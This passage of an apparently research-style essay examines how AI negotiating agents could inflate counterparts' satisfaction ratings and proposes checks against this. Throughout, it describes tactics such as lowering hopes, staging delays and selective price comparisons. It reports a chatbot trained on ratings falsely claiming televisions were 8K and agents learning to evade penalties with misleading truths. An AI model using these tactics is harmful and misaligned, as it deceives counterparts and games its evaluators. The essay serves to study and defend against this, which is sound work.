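The experiment would need many more people than the sugar-bowl study. If ratings vary as much as the sellers' satisfaction did there, it would need about 160 people who receive praise and 160 who don't to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points. The experiment could also test the effect of questions with the same 320 people, because half of each group would get them.

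Vaccaro and Curhan propose experiments that would vary an agent's overall warmth on a scale from 0 to 100. These experiments wouldn't separate the effects of praise from those of questions, because an agent instructed to be warmer may do more of both.

Researchers could also have the same four agents negotiate with AI counterparts. If compliments raised the ratings given by AI counterparts but not those given by people, contestants in a competition like MIT's could rank higher by adding praise that people wouldn't care about.

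## Raising ratings by framing the same deal differently

A counterpart's satisfaction with a deal depends partly on what they compare it with. A supplier who hoped for $1.20 a box will probably be disappointed with $1.10, while one who feared $1.00 will probably be relieved. Psychologists call this comparison a reference point, which can be an expectation, a target, an alternative or what somebody else got. An agent that shifts the counterpart's reference point can raise its own rating without improving the terms. In some experiments, people were happier with an offer or a result that was worse for them.

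### Outcome and expectation

Oliver, Balakrishnan and Barry (1994), in *Outcome Satisfaction in Negotiation*, tested a model in which satisfaction depends on the outcome and on how far it exceeds or falls short of what the negotiator expected. Novemsky and Schweitzer (2004), in *What makes negotiators happy*, write the model in roughly this form:

satisfaction = *k* + *b₁* × outcome + *b₂* × (outcome − expectation)

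Here *k* is a constant, and researchers estimate the weights *b₁* and *b₂* from data. Improving the outcome by one point adds *b₁* + *b₂* to satisfaction, because it also raises the outcome relative to the expectation. Lowering the expectation by one point adds *b₂*, and the agent's principal gives up nothing.

Novemsky and Schweitzer compared this model with others. They had 188 business students predict a price for a used truck, bargain over it in pairs, and then rate their satisfaction with the outcome and the process. The table shows how much of the variation in satisfaction each model explained, adjusted for its number of factors.

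| What the model uses | Buyers | Sellers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| Price and the other side's estimated gain | 3.3% | 13.6% |
| Price and the gap from expectation | 8.9% | 6.4% |
| How well students thought they did compared with others in the same role | 22.8% | 16.5% |
| All of these | 21.1% | 18.5% |

The gap from expectation helped explain buyers' satisfaction but not sellers', which only partly supports the expectancy model. Price alone explained very little of either side's satisfaction.

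The best predictor of satisfaction was how well students thought they had done compared with others, although nobody had told them what the others got. They rated this on the same form as their satisfaction, and someone who feels good about a deal may assume that it beat other people's. To find out whether the comparison causes the satisfaction, researchers have to change the comparison experimentally.

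### A desk that always sells for $70

Suppose an agent is selling a desk. Its principal could get $40 elsewhere, and the buyer could get a similar desk for $90. At $70, the principal gains $30 and the buyer gains $20. Using made-up weights, the buyer's rating on a 7-point scale is:

4 + 0.02 × buyer's gain + 0.04 × (reference price − price paid)

| What happens before the sale at $70 | Buyer's reference price | Rating |
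| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent opens at $70 and won't move | $60, which the buyer had hoped to reach by haggling | 4.0 |
| The agent opens at $110, then offers $95, $80 and $70 | $85, which the buyer came to expect | 5.0 |
| The buyer offers $70 and the agent accepts at once | $55, which the buyer now thinks would have been enough | 3.8 |
| The buyer offers $70 and the agent accepts after a delay | $70 | 4.4 |
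| The agent mentions that similar desks sell for $80, then agrees to $70 | $80 | 4.8 |

The buyer pays the same price and gains $20 every time, but the rating varies by 1.2 points. To raise the rating from 4.0 to 5.0 by cutting the price instead, the agent would have to give up about $17, more than half of its principal's gain.

An agent that has reason to care about both profit and ratings might charge more than $70. If it opens at $110 and sells for $80, the buyer gains only $10, but the price is $5 below what she had come to expect. She rates the agent 4.4 as a result, higher than the 4.0 she gave an agent that simply asked for $70.

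### Opening high and accepting slowly

The low rating for instant acceptance in this example has experimental support. Novemsky and Schweitzer describe a 2002 study by Adam Galinsky and colleagues in which negotiators were less satisfied when the other side immediately accepted their first offer, even when they had earned more. Kray and Gelfand, in *Relief versus Regret*, attribute this to upward counterfactuals, or thoughts about how things could have gone better.

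An AI agent can accept an offer in a second, so it is especially likely to cause this disappointment. The agent could easily prevent it by waiting a few minutes, or by asking for $75 before agreeing to $70.

But the disappointment is often justified, because instant acceptance is evidence that the other side would have taken less. The desk buyer who thinks $55 would have been enough is right. An agent that waits before accepting hides this useful evidence from the counterpart. *First Offers in Negotiations* lists past experience of making a first offer as one factor in who makes the next one, so the evidence may also affect how the counterpart bargains in future.

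The evidence on extreme openings is less favourable to the agent. In *Winning a battle but losing the war*, Maaravi, Pazy and Ganzach (2014) studied buyers who used their first offer as an anchor, meant to pull the final price towards it. These buyers made more profit, but the sellers thought their own results were worse than expected and were less willing to negotiate with those buyers again. In a second experiment, set in a market, anchoring reduced total profits because it caused more impasses and longer negotiations.

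This result is consistent with the expectancy model, in which a high opening raises the rating only if the counterpart's expectation moves further than the price does. If the desk buyer has checked prices and still expects to pay $60, the agent that opens at $110 and sells for $80 gets a rating of 3.4 instead of 4.4. The tactic should therefore work best on people who don't know the market, such as someone selling a house for the first time, and worst on a supplier who quotes prices every day.

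Agents could also open with a range, such as "$80 to $90". In *Tandem Anchoring*, Ames and Mason found that some range offers improve the relationship without worsening the deal. Recipients can take both ends of the range as signals of the other side's limit, and an extreme counteroffer seems less polite after a range. For a selling agent whose real limit is $40, the range is useful partly because it misleads the buyer about that limit.

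### Lowering the counterpart's hopes

*The Impact of Minimum Goals and Aspirations on Judgments of Success* (Thompson, 1995) kept the settlement the same and changed people's goals. In one scenario, psychology students imagined selling a house for $225,000 when the least they would accept was $150,000. Their aspiration, the most they could hope to get, was $250,000, $300,000 or $350,000. They rated their success at 6.02, 4.88 and 4.41 respectively on a 7-point scale.

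Thompson's result may exaggerate the effect of hopes alone, because the scenario described the aspiration as the highest price conceivable in the current market. A higher aspiration therefore also implied a more valuable house. A seller who gets $225,000 for a house that might have fetched $350,000 has some reason to feel less successful.

Another experiment gives stronger evidence that ratings can mislead. Everyone imagined selling a property for $40,000, exactly halfway between their minimum and their aspiration.

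| Minimum | Aspiration | Gain over minimum | Feeling of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $30,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 | 5.10 |
| $20,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 | 4.80 |
| $10,000 | $70,000 | $30,000 | 4.58 |

The people who gained least over their minimum felt most successful, so an evaluator who used their ratings instead of the value they claimed would rank the three groups in reverse order.

An agent could exploit this by describing the market as unfavorable to its counterpart before making an offer. Lowering the counterpart's hopes may also get the agent a better price, since Thompson found that aspirations affected what people demanded as well as how successful they felt.

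Galinsky, Mussweiler and Medvec found a similar pattern in *Disconnecting Negotiated Outcomes and Evaluations* (2002). Negotiators who focused on their target price got better results than those who focused on their lower bound, the worst result they would accept, but were less satisfied. In the last of three experiments, the researchers reminded people of their lower bound after the negotiation, and those who had focused on their targets became more satisfied.

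The reminder came after the outcome was settled, so it could change only how people felt. An agent could send a similar reminder between the signing and the survey, such as telling a supplier that the price is well above its other offer. If that is true, the message is honest, but it would raise the rating without any change in the deal or in how the agent bargained.

A reminder sent during the negotiation can also make the deal worse for the person who receives it. Schaerer, Schweinsberg and colleagues (2019), in *Win-win in distributive negotiations*, asked 306 people online to imagine selling a condominium, with a minimum price of $320,000 and a target of $580,000. The buyer's message offered $450,000, and some versions ended with a question.

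| Question after the offer | Seller's counteroffer | Lowest price the seller would accept | Satisfaction with the offer (1–7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $506,778 | $466,515 | 4.91 |
| How does it compare with your minimum? | $470,200 | $433,900 | 5.37 |
| How does it compare with your target? | $522,717 | $484,899 | 4.16 |

The question about the minimum contains no claim, but it lowered the average counteroffer by about $37,000 and made sellers happier with the same offer. Professional salespeople also made lower counteroffers and were more satisfied when asked about their fallback offer than when asked about their target.

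Schaerer and colleagues call this a win-win. The buyer gains, but the seller gains only if the extra satisfaction is worth more to them than the money they stop asking for. The participants also rated an opening offer and never completed a deal, so their higher satisfaction might not have lasted through a full negotiation.

Asking about the minimum backfires when the counterpart has a good alternative. In another scenario, the owner of a restaurant chain already had an offer of $9.5 million, and the buyer offered $7.5 million. The question reduced satisfaction from 2.04 to 1.54 and led to higher demands. An agent that doesn't know its counterpart's alternatives would be taking a risk by asking.

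People rarely use this tactic unprompted. Among 304 MBA students in real-time negotiations, only four asked how their offer compared with the other side's minimum. When the researchers made other participants choose between asking about the minimum and asking about the target, most preferred the target, and many of the undergraduates said they wanted to be polite or avoid giving offence. An agent that learns by trial and error wouldn't avoid the question for those reasons, so it might find the tactic.

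### What others paid and what the agent gained

To compare other reference points, Novemsky and Schweitzer asked 265 people at a train station to imagine buying an old coin for $80 when they would have paid up to $110. Some also learned what a friend had paid for a similar coin, or the lowest price the seller would have accepted. The table shows their satisfaction on a 9-point scale.

| | Seller's lowest price unknown | Seller would have taken $70 | Seller would have taken $30 |
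| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friend paid $100 | 7.31 | 6.63 | 3.83 |
| Friend's price unknown | 5.68 | 4.73 | 3.10 |
| Friend paid $60 | 4.41 | 4.17 | 3.80 |

Buyers were happier if their friend had paid more. But they were much less happy when they learned that the seller would have taken $30, and they seemed slightly disappointed even when the figure was $70, although that difference could be due to chance.

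They might have felt guilty about getting more of the surplus than the seller, or annoyed at having missed a lower price. A follow-up with 155 students supports the second explanation. Without a friend's price to compare with, the students rated their satisfaction 2.77 when the seller would have accepted $50, so that both sides gained $30. The rating rose to 5.36 when the seller's limit was $70, and to 6.04 when it was $80 and the seller gained nothing.

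So an agent that has taken most of the surplus will get a better rating if it doesn't reveal this. Most counterparts would expect it to keep its limit private, as bargainers normally do. Falsely claiming to have gained nothing might not raise the rating more than silence does. The students who believed the seller had gained nothing averaged 6.04, not much more than the 5.68 average among the people at the train station who knew nothing about the seller's limit. The comparison is rough, though, because these were different groups.

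Comparisons with other people had a weaker effect in a real negotiation. Novemsky and Schweitzer had 354 students bargain over the used truck, then pretended to have forgotten the survey and began discussing the results. They asked one pair for its price, which was usually $5,500 in some sessions and $4,500 in others, then handed out the survey. Buyers who heard the higher price were 1.1 points more satisfied on a scale with a range of 20, as were sellers who heard the lower price.

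The effect is about 5% of the scale, though Novemsky and Schweitzer call it dramatic. It is statistically significant only in a one-sided test. Every pair in a session of about 20 heard the same price, so there were only about nine independent groups. The direction is probably right, since it matches the coin studies, but someone who has just bargained for up to 40 minutes has many other things to base a rating on.

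An AI agent that buys from thousands of suppliers has an unusual advantage here because it knows what they all accepted. Unless a supplier got the worst deal of all, the agent can choose which prices to mention and truthfully tell it about another supplier that did worse.

This tactic works less well on people who have better information. In a study of 202 airport passengers, a friend's price changed satisfaction with the coin by 2.6 points without an expert valuation, and by significantly less when an appraiser had valued the coin at $45. A carefully chosen comparison should therefore do less to please a supplier that follows published prices.

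An agent could also negotiate fewer issues. Novemsky and Schweitzer cite a 2003 study by Naquin in which people were less satisfied after negotiating many issues than few, because they worried about missed opportunities. If the box retailer's agent fixed the delivery time and discussed only the price, the supplier might well feel better about the result, but both sides would lose the chance to trade price for faster delivery.

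### Honest, misleading and false framing

A frame is honest if it is true and fairly represents what the agent knows. It is misleading if each statement is true but the agent selects or stages things to create a false belief. A false statement is something the agent knows to be untrue. The desk sale could involve all three:

| Framing | Example | Buyer's rating | Buyer's economic result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
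| Honest | "Similar desks usually sell for about $80," when they do | Rises if the buyer had expected to pay less | Same at $70, or worse if the buyer stops pushing for $60 |
| Misleading | Mentioning the one desk that sold for $100 when most sold for $65 | Rises if the buyer takes it as typical | Same at $70, or worse if the buyer agrees to pay more |
| False | "I can't go below $70," when the limit is $40 | May rise if the buyer believes it | Worse if the buyer would otherwise have got a lower price |

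The buyer judges the deal by what she believes, so she might give the same 5 to an agent that told her the usual price and to one that made up a price.

Honest framing can also leave the buyer worse off. Someone who learns the true market price may stop holding out for an unrealistic bargain, and the question about the seller's minimum lowered counteroffers even though it contained no false claim. But a buyer who learned everything the agent knew would have little reason to feel deceived by an honest comparison, and good reason to resent a misleading or false one.

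Some staging seems fairly harmless. If an agent has already decided to accept $70, pausing before it answers does not harm the buyer and probably makes her happier. Curhan and colleagues call subjective value a good in itself, and on that view the pause gives her something worth having. But the pause also makes the rating less useful for choosing between agents, because an agent that pauses looks better than one that offers the same terms immediately.

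A principal that wants repeat business has a more practical reason for caution: satisfaction based on a false comparison can disappear if the buyer later hears what others paid. In the coin study, when people knew nothing about the seller's limit, satisfaction differed by 2.9 points depending on whether a friend had paid $100 or $60. A rating collected minutes after the deal would miss any such later disappointment.

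### AI sellers that open high

Designers have already built some of these tactics into negotiating agents, including Pilot, with its high opening and gradual concessions.

*How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* tested high opening offers in negotiations between language models. The researchers told the AI sellers to start above their target price but didn't give them a figure. They ran 322 negotiations per condition with each of four models, and the AI buyers filled in the SVI afterwards.

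The higher openings reduced the buyers' average utility by 0.37 to 0.63, depending on the model. A utility of 1 means the buyer paid its target price, and 0 means it paid the most it should accept. The buyers' satisfaction with the outcome changed by no more than 0.05 points. In one example, a buyer paid $2,450 for an apartment instead of $2,150 and gave higher process and relationship ratings.

The researchers suggest that the buyers saw the sellers' concessions as a success. Another possibility is that price hardly affects AI raters' scores, as in the chair negotiations of the MIT competition. The sellers' ratings are evidence against this for three of the four models. GPT-4, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 sellers reported significantly higher satisfaction when they opened high and got better prices, and the GPT-4 and Llama 3 sellers rated their own outcome almost 0.4 points higher. These increases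 may be due to the price or to having carried out the instructed strategy. With GPT-4o, neither side's outcome rating changed much, so insensitivity to price remains a good explanation.

These sellers opened high because the researchers told them to, so the study doesn't show whether an agent rewarded for ratings would learn to do it. But in these simulations, a high opening earned sellers much more and hardly lowered buyers' ratings, so an agent trained against such buyers on a weighted sum of earnings and ratings would usually be rewarded for opening high. A large enough weight on ratings could reverse this with GPT-4 and Qwen2.5 buyers, whose outcome ratings fell slightly. The results of Maaravi and colleagues suggest that people may react worse to high openings than these AI buyers did, in which case the agent would have learned a tactic that annoys human buyers.

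Researchers could test whether ratings encourage these tactics by training two copies of an agent, one rewarded only for its own gain and the other also rewarded for the counterpart's rating. They could then compare negotiations that ended at the same price. If the second copy opened higher, waited longer before accepting or talked more about what other people had paid, it would have learned to improve the buyer's opinion of the deal without improving the deal.

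## Checks that make satisfaction ratings harder to game

Evaluators can make ratings harder to inflate by asking counterparts again once they know more, or by watching what they do after the deal. Each check misses some ways of inflating ratings. For example, telling a desk buyer what the seller would have accepted exposes a misleading price comparison but does nothing about empty praise.

### Asking again after disclosure

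Suppose two agents each sell a desk that their principal could sell elsewhere for $40. Each buyer could get a similar desk for $90. The candid agent truthfully tells its buyer that such desks usually sell for about $75, and agrees to $65. The bluffing agent opens at $120, invents a rival buyer and comes down to $75. Its buyer is relieved because she had come to expect to pay $90.

After collecting ratings, the evaluator tells both buyers that any price between $40 and $90 would have benefited both sides, and how much the seller gained. Suppose each buyer now compares her price with the midpoint, $65. The made-up weights from the earlier desk example then give these ratings:

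| | Candid agent | Bluffing agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price | $65 | $75 |
| Buyer's gain | $25 | $15 |
| Price the buyer expected | $75 | $90 |
| Rating before disclosure | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Rating after disclosure | 4.5 | 3.9 |

The candid agent's rating falls too, even though it split the gains evenly. This is the main objection to disclosure, and real ratings support it. In Novemsky and Schweitzer's coin study, buyers were dissatisfied when they knew the seller had gained as much as they had.

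The evaluator can deal with this general drop by comparing the agents with each other. If both buyers dwell on the $40 the seller would have taken, their ratings fall further, to 3.5 and 2.9, but the gap is still 0.6. In this model, the gap depends only on the difference in price, as long as both buyers use the same reference point.

When a negotiation covers several issues, the evaluator can show the counterpart every possible deal. A supplier who settled for $1.10 a box with delivery in two weeks would then see that $1.20 with delivery in one week would have been better for both sides. This disclosure also catches an agent that was pleasant but missed a good trade.

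A company would be reluctant to tell real suppliers how much it would have paid, because they will then ask for more next year. Disclosure is better suited to tests in which the evaluator invents both sides' limits. Zhang and colleagues already know both limits in TERMS-Bench, though their simulated counterpart doesn't rate anybody.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried a similar check in *RLHS* on chatbots that give shopping advice. They trained the chatbots on ratings from a simulated customer, played by a larger language model. The customer might want a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot could see the product details. Utility was −1 if the customer bought something unsuitable and 0 if they bought nothing. For a suitable purchase, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

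When the customer rated the chatbot right after the conversation, training steadily raised satisfaction while utility fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot falsely claimed that two televisions were 8K. When the customer learned how the purchase had turned out before rating the chatbot, satisfaction and utility rose together. Liang and colleagues also report that this method improved both in a study with human users.

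However, a television's owner will eventually notice its resolution, while the desk buyer may never learn that the seller would have taken $40. In a negotiation, the evaluator therefore has to supply the missing information. Doing this with an AI negotiator's counterparts is a proposed extension of the shopping research.

People may also overlook what they have been shown. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real belongings for 69 employees in four parallel versions of an office market. In two versions, some people had Claude Opus 4.5 as their agent and others had the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

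Before answering a survey, participants saw their results from all four versions, but not which model had acted for them. They still rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Of the 28 people who were represented once by each model in the mixed versions, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

These people were rating deals made on their own behalf, so they were principals rather than counterparts. The fairness scale also ran from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). If the ends stood for buyer and seller, bad deals for Haiku's buyers and bad deals for its sellers would cancel out in the average. Even so, the result suggests that evaluators should tell people the comparison directly, as in "the other agent got $65 for this bicycle", rather than leave them to find it among dozens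 of trades.

### Asking again after weeks

A later survey detects boosts in satisfaction that wear off. The pleasure of a compliment may last an afternoon, and a misleading price comparison keeps a buyer satisfied only until they hear what other people paid. Companies can use this check with real suppliers because delaying the survey doesn't reveal the principal's limits.

Some effects of bad treatment last beyond the conversation. In four studies, Campagna, Mislin and colleagues (*Strategic consequences of emotional misrepresentation in negotiation*, 2016) found that faking anger gained negotiators little in the deal and did lasting damage to trust. In the last study, a day after the negotiation, people who had faced faked anger were still less willing to invest in a project, according to a British Psychological Society summary reposted in Climateer Invest's *Using psychological negotiating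 tricks can blowback on you* (2016).

A day is much shorter than the weeks that may pass before a supplier compares notes with others. The proposal to judge AI agents by late ratings is also based on a study of human negotiators.

Delayed surveys lose respondents. Only 52 of the 69 people in the office market finished Anthropic's survey, even though they worked for the company. Suppliers who hear from a former customer six weeks later will probably answer less often.

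The evaluator can check the first survey to see whether the loss matters. If suppliers who ignored the second survey had rated the agent 4.2 on the first, and the others 5.4, the later average is probably too high. Comparing each supplier's second rating with their own first one removes this distortion, but it can't show how opinions changed among the suppliers who didn't answer again.

Late ratings also reflect what has happened since the negotiation. A supplier whose invoice is overdue may rate the agent lower for it. Assigning agents to suppliers at random would spread such problems evenly among the agents.

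### A real choice of partner

Counterparts lose nothing by saying they would negotiate with the same party again, and more than nine in ten students said so in the business-school course that Townsend and colleagues analysed. A choice that affects the counterpart's income should be more informative.

The first experiment on faked anger came close to this. According to Climateer Invest's page, 140 people recruited online imagined negotiating pay for a freelance task, up to a maximum of $50. The employer's messages followed an angry, neutral or positive script. One angry reply to the participant's offer was "this is really getting on my nerves". Every script ended with an offer of $25, which most people accepted.

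Then a different employer offered $25 for the same type of task. More than half of the people who had received angry messages left the first employer, compared with 17% of the others. The less people said they trusted the first employer, the more likely they were to switch.

The pay was the same, so the script's tone must have caused the difference. But the cheerful employer was also following a script, and few people left after a neutral or cheerful one, so this isn't evidence that people punish insincerity. Letting people choose their partner will detect an agent they resent, but not flattery or a lie that nobody has noticed.

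Because participants only imagined the job and both offers paid the same, they lost no money by switching. An evaluator could pay people a bonus to switch. If half of an agent's counterparts switch once the bonus reaches $3, the agent's goodwill is worth about $3 to a typical counterpart. A principal could use this figure, which a rating can't provide, to decide how much profit to give up for goodwill.

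One drawback is that each choice is only a yes or a no, so comparing agents requires many people. An evaluator would need about 170 people per agent to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference between an agent that loses 17% of its counterparts and one that loses 30%.

To keep people from choosing an agent because it is easy to exploit, the evaluator can have them pick a partner for a joint task with fixed pay, where an agent that gives in easily earns them nothing extra. The choice should be between two AI agents, because Erlei and colleagues found that some people will pay to avoid software altogether.

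In the experiment that let people choose which of three AI systems to continue with, people chose the flattering one most often, but only the conversation was at stake. Repeating the experiment with money at stake would show whether people still choose the flattering system when doing so costs them money.

### How well the counterpart does the work

A supplier who resents an agent may deliver the boxes late or make them badly. Checking the boxes' quality and delivery time measures what the principal wants, and an agent would find it harder to influence those results with pleasant words than to influence a questionnaire.

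In another experiment on faked anger, 186 students negotiated working conditions in pairs for half an hour, and the researchers paid those playing employers to act neutral, happy or angry. Every pair reached an agreement. In a surprise task afterwards, candidates could invest money in their employer, and those who had faced anger invested less or nothing. Jang and Bottom (2022), in *Tactical anger in negotiation*, also found that expressed anger generally reduced trust and harmed how deals were carried out when two people bargained freely.

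Ratings and work can even move in opposite directions. In a further study by Hart and Schweitzer, 188 people either negotiated a three-part contract or received a fixed one, then counted letters for the employer. The scripted final offer was the same in both groups.

| | Negotiated | Fixed contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction with the process (SVI, 1–7) | 3.31 | 2.87 |
| Satisfaction with the outcome (SVI, 1–7) | 3.28 | 3.30 |
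| Perceived conflict with the employer (1–7) | 4.33 | 3.79 |
| Strings attempted | 33.9 | 35.2 |
| Strings counted correctly | 23.9 | 29.6 |

People who had negotiated liked the process more but did about a fifth less correct work. An evaluator looking only at the ratings would have thought negotiating was better for the employer. Neither SVI score significantly predicted how much work people did, but each extra point of perceived conflict was associated with about five fewer correct strings.

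This is a limited warning about ratings. The SVI scales in this study were short and unreliable (0.59 for process), and unreliable scales predict any outcome poorly. The researchers also left out the relationship subscale, which covers trust. On a separate scale, people who trusted the employer more did more work, but this association no longer held once the analysis controlled for perceived conflict. Like the earlier wage studies, this one compared negotiating only with not negotiating.

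The study also shows why a retailer has to inspect the boxes as well as count them. Both groups attempted about the same number of strings, so an employer who counted only attempts would have seen no difference between them. In another of the experiments, many people filled in every answer, for instance by typing 99 each time.

It should also compare each supplier with its own earlier record, since some suppliers are always late. Hart and Schweitzer did the equivalent in their last study by counting how many items people moved on a screen before and after the wage discussion.

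This check is of little use in what George Mason University calls a low-ERRO context, where a counterpart's feelings hardly affect the economic result.

The conduct of the agent's own side can also confound the results. Campagna, Mislin and Bottom (2019) found that negotiators who had used anger felt guilty and tried to ease their guilt while carrying out the deal. An aggressive person might therefore repair some of the damage afterwards. When an AI agent sends the angry messages, the staff who later handle the contract may not know about them, and so would have no reason to make amends.

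For AI negotiators, this check is mostly a proposal. Fogg and Nass showed that the method works with machines by measuring how hard people worked for a computer that had helped them, but that computer didn't negotiate.

### Counterparts who got the same result

An agent can buy good ratings with its principal's money. To catch this, an evaluator can group suppliers by how much they gained over their BATNAs and compare the agents within each group. Suppose two agents each negotiate with 100 suppliers:

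| Supplier's gain | Generous agent | Firm agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 points | 4.5 (20 suppliers) | 4.8 (60 suppliers) |
| 30 points | 5.5 (80 suppliers) | 5.8 (40 suppliers) |
| Average rating | 5.3 | 5.2 |

The generous agent has the higher average only because it gave more suppliers a good deal. Among suppliers who did equally well, the firm agent scores 0.3 points higher.

This check needs no new questions, only enough negotiations to fill each group. Impasses should form their own group. Vaccaro and colleagues partly applied it in the MIT competition by analysing completed deals separately, although those deals still differed in price.

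The comparison doesn't separate good manners from manipulation. The firm agent may have listened more carefully, or it may have lowered suppliers' hopes before making an offer. If it lowered their hopes, it does well on this check by gaming the rating, so an evaluator should also use disclosure.

Suppliers who reach the same result with different agents may differ in other ways. A supplier who gets 30 points from a firm agent is probably a good bargainer and may feel proud of the result. Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because the groups being compared are defined by results and so form only after the negotiation.

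### The same offers in different words

An evaluator can fix the offers in advance by writing one schedule of concessions, giving it to several versions of an agent, and varying only their messages. Any difference in average ratings then comes from the wording or from how people responded to it.

The technology for this exists. Kwon and colleagues trained agents to choose among five moves (propose, insist, agree, disagree and end), and they note that a separate system could turn such moves into sentences. Zhang and colleagues similarly let their simulated counterpart's mood and stance affect its messages but never its chosen economic move. An evaluator could separate the tested agent's moves from its messages in the same way.

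AI researchers have run this kind of test outside price bargaining. For example, Cheng and colleagues varied a chatbot's warmth separately from its verdict on people's behaviour.

Even a strict script doesn't guarantee equal results, because people respond to it differently. In Hart and Schweitzer's first study, the employer's offers rose to 250 points on a fixed plan, but nine people accepted an earlier offer and averaged 176. If friendly wording leads more people to settle early, the evaluator has to report that along with the ratings. Otherwise a friendly agent could get high ratings and seem harmless while its counterparts accept less.

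With fixed offers, an evaluator can't detect gaming that works through the offers themselves, such as a high opening offer. The evaluator also can't tell whether a helpful explanation or empty praise raised the ratings, unless each is tested separately. And the scripted agent differs somewhat from the one the company will use, which chooses its words and offers together.

### Looking for false statements

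None of the other checks reliably finds a lie that the counterpart believes. A person or language model can look for one by comparing the transcript with what the agent knew. In the desk example, the checker would need to know that the agent would have accepted $40 and that the rival buyer didn't exist.

In PieArena, Zhu and colleagues had a judge check the claims AI agents made while negotiating. This check can run on every negotiation, but the judge makes mistakes, and somebody has to look up claims about the outside world, such as what desks usually cost.

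The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a lie. Many negotiators regard "I can't go below $70" as ordinary bluffing. If an AI agent writes that an offer is getting on its nerves, it is unclear what fact a judge could check that against. The method misses true statements that mislead, such as citing the one desk that sold for $100.

Some principals may not want an honest agent. Young, a writer for the British Psychological Society's Research Digest, describes researchers who recommend programming bots to become more deceptive after a tough negotiation, because users might otherwise be dissatisfied. In such cases, a check on false statements would protect the counterpart but go against the principal's wishes, so a marketplace or regulator may have more reason to run it than the company that owns the agent.

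When the judge finds a lie, the evaluator could tell the counterpart and let them choose a partner again. The experiments on faked anger suggest that many people would leave, since those who distrusted their partner tended to switch. But those people were reacting to hostile messages, and someone who discovers that a friendly agent lied might be more forgiving or much angrier.

### Agents that learn the checks

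An agent trained to pass a check may learn to pass it without behaving better. If false statements are penalized, it can switch to statements that are true but misleading. It can also send a flattering message shortly before a six-week follow-up survey that determines its score. Some contestants in the MIT competition may already have written their prompts to please the raters.

An agent can do this more easily with some checks than with others. Liang and colleagues argue that immediate ratings are unreliable because they depend on the customer's prediction of the outcome, which the chatbot can influence. Their method reveals an outcome from a simulation that can be kept separate from the chatbot's messages, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting it. Disclosure in a negotiation has the same advantage if the evaluator supplies the figures. An agent could still prepare the buyer by saying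 that most sellers make far more, but the simplest way to look good after disclosure is to offer a better deal.

The evaluator can also train the agent on one measure and keep others for testing only. This stops working once developers start using the test results to choose between agents.

Expensive checks can be run on a random sample of negotiations. If a lie gains the agent *g* points, and the evaluator checks a share *q* of negotiations and catches a lie in a checked negotiation with probability *d*, lying lowers the agent's expected score when the penalty is greater than *g*/(*qd*). For a lie worth 10 points, with 5% of negotiations checked and 70% of the lies in them caught, the penalty has to exceed about 286 points. With a penalty that large, an agent might stop making true claims that the judge could mistake for lies, which would leave the counterpart with less information.
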